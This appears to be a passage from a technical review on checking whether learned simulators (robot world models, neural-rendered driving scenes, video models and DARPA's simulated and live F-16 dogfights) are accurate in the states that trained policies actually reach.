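In a pilot test, Singh trained a policy in each of three simulators rebuilt from the ten recordings. These policies scored 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13 inside their simulators, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released model. In the test physics, all three fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of episodes. Each rebuilt simulator had only one head, so the policies trained in them faced no penalty for uncertain predictions.

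The three failed policies' imagined states and joint commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded training data than those of the released policy. For the policy trained in the released model, the ratio was 1.9. An engineer could have run this distance check, described earlier for dogfights, before testing the policies.

An even simpler check, comparing the training commands with the recorded ones, would have revealed part of the problem before training began. Only 12.8% of the velocity commands used to train the policies were near one of the 21 command settings in the recordings, so the simulator had no example of the robot carrying out most of them. The engineer chooses these commands, so better recordings or a narrower set of commands could fix this mismatch.

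The rebuilt simulators rarely predicted falls, which probably made matters worse. In the failed policies' imagined episodes, they predicted a fall at most 0.2% of the time. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted at most 12% of falls within the next 0.2 seconds. The policies therefore lost almost no reward for moving in ways that would topple the robot.

But failing to predict falls cannot be the whole explanation, because the released model also missed all eight falls of its own policy that Singh tested it on, and its policies still walked. Li and colleagues trained a policy on about an hour of real-robot data, which contained 180,000 transitions and no falls, and ran it on the robot. They argue that the penalty kept the policy in the narrow region the data covered, though they found it insufficient for fully stable training and suggest adding simulated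 data. The same penalty was not enough when Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads from so few recordings. One policy stood still and the other fell every time.

### A more accurate simulator in which a good policy falls

Singh tried to remedy the problem with more varied data, generating 6 million transitions in the test physics. Just over half came from the released policy and a quarter from 22 policies trained earlier. The rest contained heavy noise or random motion. Singh then trained new five-head simulators from scratch on either all of these data or a sample of 10,000 transitions.

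Before training policies in the learned simulators, Singh gave each simulator a walk test. He ran a trusted policy, in this case the released one, in the simulator and checked whether it behaved as it did in the test physics. The table gives each simulator's error on new data from the test physics, the share of imagined episodes in which the trusted policy fell, and the policy's reward for following commands as a share of what it earned in the test physics.

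| Simulator | Error, 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Falls | Reward share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% | 87% |
| 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% | 30% |
| 6 million, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% | 47% |
| 10,000 transitions | 0.130 | 0.206 | 0.432 | 8.321 | 53% | 35% |
| 10,000, trained twice as long | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.381 | 8.326 | 55% | 53% |

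The simulator in the third row is more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, yet the trusted policy falls in 39% of that simulator's imagined episodes and in none of the released model's. A separate run of the test gave 26.6% for the same simulator, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are far above the 10% limit Singh set in advance. Extending the open-loop comparison to 368 steps would also have exposed the problem.

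Singh later found two mistakes in how these simulators were trained. Training used only 10% to 20% of the data, in a single pass, and the training formula gave much less weight to variables such as body tilt and vertical speed than the formula Li's team used. The contrast in the table is therefore weak evidence about whether training from scratch can work. Even with these mistakes, the simulator passed a one-step check.

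The check's averaging may help explain how, because it gives all 45 numbers equal weight and only three of them describe tilt. Suppose every error starts at 0.10. If the tilt errors double to 0.20 while the other 42 fall to 0.09, the average error falls from 0.100 to 0.097, even though the simulator is now worse at predicting whether the robot will tip over.

Policies trained in two of the from-scratch simulators did not walk either. In the simulator trained on 6 million transitions, the five heads' predictions differed more than in the released model, so the penalty exceeded any reward the policy could earn by walking. The policy learned to stop the penalties by ending each episode immediately, and the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one over training.

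### Fine-tuning the released model

The released model was the only uncompressed simulator so far that had produced walking policies, so Singh next made small changes to copies of it by giving each a little extra training (fine-tuning) on data from the test physics. The learning rate sets how much each fine-tuning step changes the network's weights. Singh then trained two or three policies in each copy and counted the copy as failed if at least two scored below 0.15.

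| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the trusted policy's motion in the test physics better than the released model did at one step and at eight steps, but 13 failed. Only two improved at 100 steps, so fine-tuning usually improved short-range accuracy but reduced long-range accuracy.

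The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, and choosing by eight-step error led to the same result. Policies from the best three copies scored 0.60 on average, more than half a point higher than policies from the copies chosen by either measure. Choosing by error at 368 steps would have given an average only 0.07 below the best.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* had shown in 2020 that such a reversal was possible, using a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Lambert and colleagues searched for changes to a learned model that would make its controller perform worse. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the model's one-step predictions. Singh, by contrast, was only trying to fit the model to new data, as any engineer might after a round of tests.

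Nobody knows why the fine-tuned copies failed. They may have failed because fine-tuning increased the spread between the heads, and with it the penalty for walking. The spread stayed at its original level in the copies fine-tuned for five steps on walking data, and none of these failed. It rose in all the others. Singh has not tested this explanation.

The policies had little training because the work ran on a 2017 laptop. Even the two trained in the unmodified released model fell in 31% and 35% of episodes. Longer training might produce working policies from some of the failed copies, or give policies more time to exploit errors in the others.

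### How much the walk test adds

Singh ranked the released model and its 18 fine-tuned copies by how well their policies walked, then compared that ranking with several checks. The main tests were inconclusive. The rank correlation for error at 100 steps was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. Two checks, the growth rate and whether predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied, need no recorded future. Neither was clearly better than short-range error.

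The walk test did best, though only in secondary analyses. The trusted policy's reward had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores, and the spread between the heads while it walked had a rank correlation of 0.84. Among the released model and its eight compressed copies, the test had also correctly separated the three that produced walking policies from the six that did not. The trusted policy kept at least 81% of its reward in those three and at most 59% in the other six.

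Singh acknowledges that these results may have a simpler explanation. All 19 simulators descend from the released model, so the walk test may measure only how far each has moved from it. The table of fine-tuned copies supports this explanation. Multiplying the number of fine-tuning steps by the learning rate, with the original rate counted as 1, sorts 17 of the 18 copies correctly without running any policy. All 12 copies with a result of 16 or more failed, and five of the six with a result of 8 or less did not. Separating the two explanations would require training a policy in an independently built simulator that passes the walk test, but none of the simulators that Singh trained from scratch passed.

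A simulator may also be good enough for evaluating one policy but unsuitable for training another. The trusted policy rarely fell in the fine-tuned copies, and its reward varied by only a few percentage points, even though most of the copies failed as training environments. An agency might reasonably have used any of them to predict how well that one policy follows commands.

For a fighter jet, the trusted policy might be an existing autopilot with a long record of real flights. Running it in the simulator would be an easy way to find gross errors before anyone trains a new policy there. But an autopilot that never flies close to a stall could perform perfectly in a simulator that is badly wrong near stall.

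## Camera simulators when a policy leaves the recorded path

The walking robot's policy received its state as 45 numbers. A self-driving car's policy receives camera images, whose content depends on where the car has driven. The state therefore includes the camera's position and direction, as well as conditions such as rain and glare. A simulator for such a policy has to produce accurate images anywhere the policy drives, even though it is built from recordings of another driver's route.

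### How a simulator rebuilds a recorded scene

A car drives down a real street, recording camera images and usually lidar (distances measured by laser). A program then fits a three-dimensional model of the street to the recording and renders images from new positions.

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores the scene in a neural network. Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *NeuRAD*, describe a version built for driving. To work out what the camera sees in one direction, the program follows a ray out from the camera and samples points along it. At each point $i$, the network gives an opacity $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and a set of numbers $f_i$ describing its appearance. The result for the ray is

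$$f = \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j),$$

so each point counts in proportion to its own opacity and to how much light gets past the points in front of it. Three points with opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 get weights of 0.10, 0.72 and 0.16, and the camera mostly sees the second. Another network turns these results into pixels. Training takes about an hour on one graphics processor and adjusts the networks until the rendered images and distances match the recording. NeuRAD stores each vehicle separately from the background, which lets an engineer move or remove it, or add another.

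Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small, partly transparent ellipsoids. It can draw them in real time because it wastes no computation on empty space.

### Why the recording leaves the scene ambiguous

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LidaRF* that street scenes are hard to rebuild because the cameras move along a nearly straight line and take images further apart at higher speeds. If a small mark is 20 metres straight ahead of the car and the model wrongly places it 25 metres away, it still appears at the centre of every recorded image as the car drives towards it. But if the camera moves two metres to the side, the mark appears 4.6 degrees off centre when it should appear 5.7 degrees off. Lidar removes this ambiguity where a beam hit the mark, but it cannot supply the far side of a parked van that neither sensor recorded.

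A small change in heading is enough to expose these errors. At 15 metres per second, a car heading two degrees away from the recorded direction is two metres off the path in about four seconds.

### Image quality two and three metres away

Tonderski and colleagues measured the effect by moving the simulated cameras sideways or vertically. No real images existed from the new positions, so they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. Lower is better. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ReconDreamer#*, report newer results on the same test, which uses recordings from a dataset called PandaSet:

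| Method | No shift | 2 m sideways | 3 m sideways | 1 m vertically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRAD (2024) | 25.0 | 72.3 | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| Street Gaussians | 14.6 | 66.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| ReconDreamer (2025) | 16.1 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| ReconDreamer# (2026) | 12.8 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 53.7 |

Newer methods have improved on NeuRAD's scores, but progress has been slower off the recorded path than on it. From NeuRAD to ReconDreamer#, FID fell by 49% on the path and by 27% two metres away from it. The newest images from two metres away still have an FID about twice as high as NeuRAD's images from the recorded path had in 2024.

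Scores on the recorded path can also favour a method that does worse away from it. Street Gaussians, which uses Gaussian splatting, beats ReconDreamer on the recorded path but loses to it at every shift from that path. The contrast is larger on Waymo's driving recordings, where Street Gaussians reproduces the recorded images far more accurately than FreeVS, a method that generates new views. At a six-metre shift, however, Street Gaussians has an FID of 213, against 121 for FreeVS (lower is better).

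### Repairing the images with a generative model

Most of the recent improvement comes from generative models that repair flawed renderings. To learn this, a model needs pairs of flawed and real images, but no real images exist off the recorded path. Liu and colleagues therefore render a video from a shifted path, build a second reconstruction from that video alone, and use it to render the original path. The second reconstruction uses no real images from the original path, so its errors there resemble those caused by a sideways shift, and the recorded images can be used for comparison. The repair model trains on these pairs, the main reconstruction improves, and the process repeats. Over four generations of the repair model, FID at a six-metre shift on the Waymo recordings fell from 108 to 95.

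A repaired image can look realistic but show the scene inaccurately, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. FID does not check whether a particular lane line is in the right place. When they added the repair cycle without their improved road model, FID at six metres improved from 112 to 100, but a score for how well detected lanes matched their true positions dropped slightly, from 56.6 to 56.0. With the improved road model, which keeps the road close to the surface measured by lidar, the lane score rose to 58.3. Very low FID scores therefore warrant some caution. *Drive2Gauss* (2026) reports an FID of 101 for images rendered directly at a four-metre shift and, in a separate test with a video-repair model, an FID of 9.

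A better check uses real images from the other lane. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used places where cars had driven past in different lanes, built each scene from some of the drives and tested it on the others. One of its measures was peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two images pixel by pixel on a logarithmic scale. Averaged over nine methods, the ratio fell from 20.7 dB near the training views to 15.6 dB in another lane, so the typical pixel error rose from about 9% of the full brightness range to about 17%.

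Han and colleagues concluded that generative models could not fundamentally solve the problem, which now looks too pessimistic. The model they tested did slightly worse than plain Gaussian splatting in the lane-change test, though much better when the camera only rotated. On the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues report scores of 21.6 for ReconDreamer# and 15.1 for Street Gaussians, so the repaired images are closer to what a real camera recorded. But both teams masked out vehicles and other movable objects in their cross-lane comparisons. The results therefore support the accuracy of the repaired road and buildings, but leave open whether the other cars are right, which matters more to a policy that has to avoid them.

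### What object detectors lose

An image error matters only if it changes what the policy does. As a step towards measuring this, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, ran three object detectors on real images and on NeuRAD's versions of the same views. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. On the recorded path, the scores fell by 24% for BEVFormer, 48% for PETR and 58% for FCOS3D. All three detectors were given the same images, so how good a simulator is depends on which detector it is used with.

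The team then reduced the gap by training the detectors further on images with artificial rendering flaws. It also moved the cameras sideways. Detection agreement in the table measures how closely a detector's output on the rendered images matches its output on the real ones, after correcting for the camera shift. The last row gives the precision of MapTRv2, a network that maps lane lines and road edges. Its precision on the real images was 60.6.

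| | No shift | 1 m | 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 52.0 | 77.0 | 95.7 |
| BEVFormer, detection agreement | 77.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| PETR, detection agreement | 71.3 | 63.5 | 53.8 |
| FCOS3D, detection agreement | 61.6 | 42.6 | 39.7 |
| MapTRv2, precision | 59.2 | 51.5 | 39.6 |

MapTRv2 performs almost as well on rendered images as on real ones when the camera stays on the recorded path, but it loses a third of its precision when the camera is two metres off that path. A test limited to the recorded path would have missed nearly all of this drop.

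Bad rendering may be only part of the cause. Views from a car straddling the road edge are rare in training data, so the detectors might do worse there with real images too. Lindström and colleagues found evidence of this when they rotated the cameras. At 90 degrees, MapTRv2's precision dropped to about 5 on one set of scenes, but training it on rendered images from rotated cameras raised that to 17, so part of the drop came from the network's lack of training on such views. Separating the two causes for sideways shifts would require real images from the shifted positions.

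Some detection errors may also be harmless. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared one driving policy on real and rendered views. The policy's map of its surroundings was less accurate on the rendered views, but the paper judges that the information needed for planning survived. A policy that relies on different details might plan worse on rendered views.

### Closed-loop crash tests

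*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) lets policies drive inside NeuRAD's scenes. The simulator renders the camera images, the policy plans a path, a controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car to its next position. The team took 14 recorded drives and added another vehicle, positioned so that the two would collide in about four seconds. The added vehicle was parked in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

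They tested two learned policies, UniAD and VAD, with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from predicted obstacles. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that brakes when UniAD detects something close ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| | Parked | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD | 88% | 98% | 80% |
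| UniAD with correction | 35% | 92% | 79% |
| VAD | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| VAD with correction | 29% | 74% | 50% |

The team checked whether poor images had caused these crashes. In an open-loop check on the original drives, UniAD's planned positions over three seconds differed from the human driver's by 1.16 metres with real images and 1.24 metres with rendered ones. A more useful check used the views that arose during the crash tests. When a parked vehicle was 5 to 25 metres ahead, UniAD detected it at least 97% of the time.

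The success of the braking rule is the best evidence that the policies were at fault. The rule used UniAD's detections from the same simulator and avoided nine out of ten parked vehicles, so the images contained enough information to stop. The simulator may still have contributed, because UniAD's planner also receives learned features that image flaws could disturb without affecting the detections. Nobody ran the same tests with real cars to check this.

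In the head-on test, the simulator is more trustworthy when it shows a policy driving straight into the other car than when it shows a successful escape. Braking cannot prevent the collision, so a policy has to swerve to score well. But Ljungbergh and colleagues warn that images develop visible flaws when the car moves far from the recorded path or gets very close to another object. Swerving takes the car into views with less support from the recording, while a policy that ignores the oncoming car stays in the lane, where the images are best.

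Simulated images from off the recorded path matter more as policies improve. The test awards 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for hitting the other vehicle more slowly. In head-on scenarios, VAD with correction averaged 1.44, and *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports 2.38 for a newer policy built on a video-generating model. A policy with a higher score has probably steered away more often, so more of its result depends on images from off the path.

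### Glare, rain and missing laser returns

A policy can also reach new sensor conditions without leaving the road. Suppose the recorded car turned left at a junction and the policy turns right, into low sun. A real camera would show glare, but a simulator built from the left turn may not show it. Lindström and colleagues used only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural rendering method for driving data could then handle lens flare or water spray. Their detector scores therefore give no evidence about those conditions. An engineer could log the sun's angle to the camera with the car's position, and treat a turn into the sun as a state that needs its own validation data.

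Lidar has a similar problem when a beam hits glass or a wet road and reflects away from the sensor. This is hard to simulate physically because it depends on sensor details that manufacturers often keep secret, so Tonderski and colleagues trained NeuRAD to predict missing returns from the recording. NeuRAD correctly predicted whether a beam would return for 96% of beams in one test. That test used other moments from the same drives, whereas beams from a car in the next lane would hit the same surfaces at different angles. Tonderski and colleagues also warn that many of NeuRAD's assumptions fail in heavy rain or snow.

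### Judging a simulator by how it ranks robots

Researchers can run a policy on a real robot arm many times without damaging anything, which makes closed-loop validation practical for several policies at once. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER, argues that a simulator should rank policies correctly and that ranking mistakes should be weighted by how serious they are.

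The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ succeeds at a rate $x_i$ in reality and $y_i$ in the simulator, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if every simulated score is too low. It can be high when the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and low when the order is right but the points don't form a line.

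SIMPLER's alternative is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes every other policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and finds the largest gap in real success rate among those pairs. It then averages these gaps over the $N$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |x_i - x_j| \cdot v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

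Here are three invented simulators and three invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80% | 50% | 45% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 30% | 35% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Simulator 2 | 60% | 58% | 20% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Simulator 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which differ by only 5 points in reality. The violations are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.03. Simulator 3 also swaps one pair, A and B, so anyone who trusted it would choose a policy that is 30 points worse. Simulator 2 ranks the policies correctly despite a much lower correlation than simulator 1. Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.5 for both simulator 1 and simulator 3, so it doesn't distinguish a 5-point mistake from a 30-point one.

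None of these measures is enough alone. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. A simulator can also easily get a low rank violation in that case, because ranking two policies in the wrong order carries only a small penalty.

### Video models as simulators

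The newest simulators for robot arms are video-generating models, which work much like the learned copy of Doom but produce realistic camera images. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google's robot policies in a simulator built on Veo, the company's video model.

*ProWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other video models. Its model overrated weak policies. According to the fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would score about 26% in the model, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 79%. Adding recordings of failures to the training data lowered the weaker policy's score to about 19%. Similarly, the walking robot's simulators rarely predicted falls after training on recordings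 that contained none.

A correlation of 0.95 is high, but it comes from only 12 combinations of a policy and a task. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.99 by the usual approximation, so the small rise from 0.93 that came with the failure data could be chance. Mixing tasks can also make a simulator look better than it is. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that predicts 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one, ranks the policies wrongly on both. Its Pearson correlation over the four pairs is still 0.96, because its predictions reflect the large difference in difficulty between the tasks. A result used to choose between policies should therefore include the ranking within each task.

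Realistic images are not enough to validate a camera simulator. *World-in-World* (2025) had agents use video models to predict the results of possible actions when planning their next move, and measured how often the agents completed their tasks. Better-looking video did not guarantee more success. Controllability, meaning how faithfully the video follows the commanded action, mattered more. Training an existing model further on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. *WorldArena* (2026) found that commercial models such as Veo 3.1 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures specific to robotics.

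Lindström and colleagues found that FID was a strong indicator of how far detectors disagreed between real and rendered images, but they studied reconstructed streets, which fail differently from video models. In a reconstructed street, a vehicle model calculates where the camera goes, so the images are the main thing that can be wrong. A video model also has to predict what the action does. If the gripper closes beside a cup and the video shows the cup rising anyway, the prediction is wrong even though every frame may look perfect.

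### What a good ranking permits

If a simulator has ranked five policies correctly, an engineer has good grounds for using it to compare those five on the same tasks. Using it on a sixth assumes that the sixth will encounter the same kinds of simulator errors. That may be reasonable for a slightly retrained version that moves similarly. It is harder to justify for a policy that reaches for the cup from the other side, especially if a wrist camera now shows surfaces that were absent from the earlier policies' images.

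Suppose three driving policies all stay within half a metre of the recorded path, and the simulator ranks them as real road tests do. A fourth policy often pulls out around parked cars and spends 30% of its time two metres or more from the path. At that distance, even BEVFormer's agreement with its output on real images had dropped from 77 to 60. The correct ranking of the first three policies is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for those views, because none of the three produced them.

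The engineer can discover this before the fourth policy drives on a road by applying the coverage measures described earlier to the policy's camera positions in the simulator. A second recording drive down the neighbouring lane would then provide real images to compare with the simulated ones.

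## From simulated dogfights to flights in the X-62A and F-16

Since 2020, DARPA has moved learned dogfighting policies from an open-source flight simulator to a modified F-16 test aircraft, and then to F-16s like those in the operational fleet. Officials and contractors have described the tactics and safety precautions in some detail, but have published almost nothing about how accurate the simulators were in the states the policies visited.

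### Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Pope and colleagues entered DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Their agent, built at Lockheed Martin, came second. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat it by 16 kills to 4 in the final, then won all five simulated fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), writing from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, attribute Heron's success to aggressive, highly accurate forward gun attacks. Banger survived the early head-on passes only in the last fight. Against other agents, Heron's agent scored 213 kills and died 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

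Pope and colleagues describe JSBSim, the flight model for both simulated F-16s, as generally considered very accurate, but that reputation does not show how accurate it is in the states an agent visits. The agents also received noise-free information about the opponent, including how fast it was rotating and how much "health" it had left. No sensor measures health, and a real pilot has to judge rotation by eye. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the competition's unrealistic features. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commentated on the final, told viewers that perfect information never happens in actual combat.

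The winning tactic depended heavily on that information. *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, in Aviation Week, describes the simulated gun as a one-degree cone. That is probably the angle from the centre line to the edge of the two-degree cone that Pope and colleagues describe. At 1,000 feet, one degree is about 17 feet. At that range, an agent whose estimate of the opponent's position was 50 feet off to one side would aim nearly three degrees wide and do no damage.

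Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week how his agent won many of its fights with Lockheed's. The two aircraft pointed at each other and both did damage, but Lockheed's nose kept slipping off target for fractions of a second while Heron's stayed on. Heron had trained for smooth control at about ten commands a second, which required the agent to anticipate its path over the next three seconds. The tactic therefore relied on the simulated F-16's nose moving as it had in training. If a real F-16's nose overshot by a degree and a half after each command, the advantage could disappear even if the simulator had the aircraft's speed and turn rate right.

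The lack of a safety rule also mattered. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 400 knots close at about 1,350 feet per second, so they cross the damage zone, which extends from 3,000 to 500 feet of separation, in 1.9 seconds. At 500 feet they are less than 0.4 seconds from colliding, and even a 9 g turn would move one of them only about 20 feet off its path in that time.

Air Force training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which excludes head-on shots. The simulation enforced neither rule, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely violated them. Banger said years of following these rules had made him reluctant to take such shots, and the agent exploited this. The agent had no such habits, so it could regularly enter states that real training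 flights are supposed to avoid.

### An F-16 that can imitate other aircraft

The trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which aimed to build pilots' trust in combat software. The original plan was to test policies in simulation, then on small drones, and then on full-size aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program skipped the drones and saved a year or more. Engineers would have learned little about an F-16's aerodynamics from drones, but drone flights might have exposed delays and software faults at lower cost.

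The full-size aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Safety pilots on board can take control from the software. According to Aerospace Testing International, the aircraft's recent upgrades include a system for running autonomous software and Lockheed Martin's Model Following Algorithm. In model following, a computer calculates how another aircraft would respond to a command, then moves the real control surfaces to produce that response. The X-62A can imitate a large drone this way. In the first flights with learned policies, it imitated an F-16, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory.

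Model following lets the X-62A imitate other aircraft, but it can also hide errors in the training simulator. Suppose the simulator and the model that the X-62A follows both overstate how quickly an F-16's nose rises. If the X-62A can match that faster response, the policy encounters in flight what it encountered in training, and the test shows no error, even though an ordinary F-16 would respond more slowly. DARPA and AFRL do not say how similar the simulator's model was to the one the X-62A followed. Errors near the stall would be harder to hide, because model following cannot produce more lift or thrust than the real aircraft has.

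### The flights from December 2022 to September 2023

In December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the X-62A in dogfights against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. AFRL counts 12 flight tests that month, including some for its own program on longer-range combat. More flights followed in April 2023, and that September the X-62A flew for two weeks against a human-piloted F-16, as Defense News reported. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the world's first such flights.

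The X-62A started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and head-on passes. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) gives the Air Force's figures of 21 test flights in all and a closest approach of 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the number of flights against a human is uncertain.

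If the official 2,000-foot figure is right, the real aircraft never got closer than that head-on. Under the AlphaDogfight damage rule, an agent that holds its aim throughout a steady head-on pass does 84% of its damage at less than 2,000 feet. The ACE agents were not Heron's agent, and their simulated gun may have worked differently, but the flights still provide no direct evidence about the part of a head-on attack where the 2020 winner could score most of its damage.

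The policies also kept changing. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. According to Aerospace America, engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. They swapped agents between and during flights, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports daily retraining. With four developers and frequent new versions, probably no version flew more than a few times. The combined data from all 21 flights could still help engineers improve a simulator, but they are weaker evidence of its accuracy for the final version of any one policy.

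### What participants said was different in flight

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the program's manager, said after the December 2022 flights that the team had met no major issues but had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA didn't identify the differences or give their size in its statement, so it's unclear from the statement whether they involved the aircraft's dynamics or something else.

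In AFRL's slightly more specific account, an official from its longer-range combat program said it was critical to fly the agents "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Another official said the flights produced data for improving both the algorithms and the vehicle models (a later section explains how engineers refit simulators from such data). Improving a vehicle model means changing its dynamics, so engineers presumably found something to correct. AFRL doesn't say what it was, or whether it concerned the imitation F-16 or another aircraft.

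The most detailed example comes from *Autonomy for the World*, a case study on Shield AI's website. Shield AI sells autonomy software and has an interest in showing that its methods work, so its account of a problem is more convincing than its account of the solution, although the problem also makes the solution look good.

Shield AI says that pilots in early flights noticed the agent closing in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made engagements difficult. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed based on distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. It gives no closing speeds, error rates or numbers of engagements before and after the change.

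This problem is hard to classify. The agent may have overshot because the simulator overstated how quickly the X-62A slows down, which would be a dynamics error. The human or simulated opponent may have turned differently from the opponents in training. Or the simulator may have been accurate, and the reward may have encouraged an approach that pilots considered unsafe. The fix suggests the last explanation, because the engineers constrained the policy's behaviour and Shield AI mentions no correction to the simulator. But a rule that slows the approach would also help if the simulator's dynamics were wrong.

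Such a rule also changes the states in which the simulator needs validation. Suppose an agent used to close at a steady 250 knots and must now keep its closing speed in knots below one twentieth of the distance in feet. The limit is 150 knots at 3,000 feet and 50 knots at 1,000 feet. Closing from 3,000 to 1,000 feet used to take 4.7 seconds and now takes at least 13. The agent flies this stretch at lower closing speeds and probably with different throttle settings, so validation data from the old approach might match few of the states it now visits.

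The team knew about some differences before the aircraft took off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron told reporters that the early simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane". An agent could pull harder than the real airframe can withstand, and the simulated aircraft would keep flying. The team added structural limits before the live flights. It also trained and tested agents on avoiding collisions and following combat training rules, according to an official update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. FLYING reports DARPA's claim that the agents broke none of these rules in the test campaign.

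The rules for the real flights moved the policies into different states from those in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet for the real flights, and crossing either would end an engagement. In the trials, the altitude floor was 1,000 feet, and Bell said that in earlier rounds Heron's agents had hit that floor in almost half of their defensive situations. Any simulator accuracy that engineers established for low-altitude fights would have had little bearing on the real flights, which took place in thinner air.

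The program left real sensors out of both the simulator and the aircraft, so sensing could hardly have differed between them. In the X-62A, the agent received the opponent's data directly. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) puts this at fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors can supply megabits every second. A delay in the data link might still have caused a difference, but errors such as a false radar warning could not occur. The flights therefore tested flying and tactics given nearly perfect knowledge of the opponent.

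| Difference | Category | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| "Some differences" from simulated results (DARPA) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vehicle models that flight data could improve (AFRL) | Dynamics | Used flight data to improve them |
| Closing too aggressively for a gunshot (Shield AI) | Probably rules of safe flight, possibly dynamics or opponent | Added a limit on closing speed to training |
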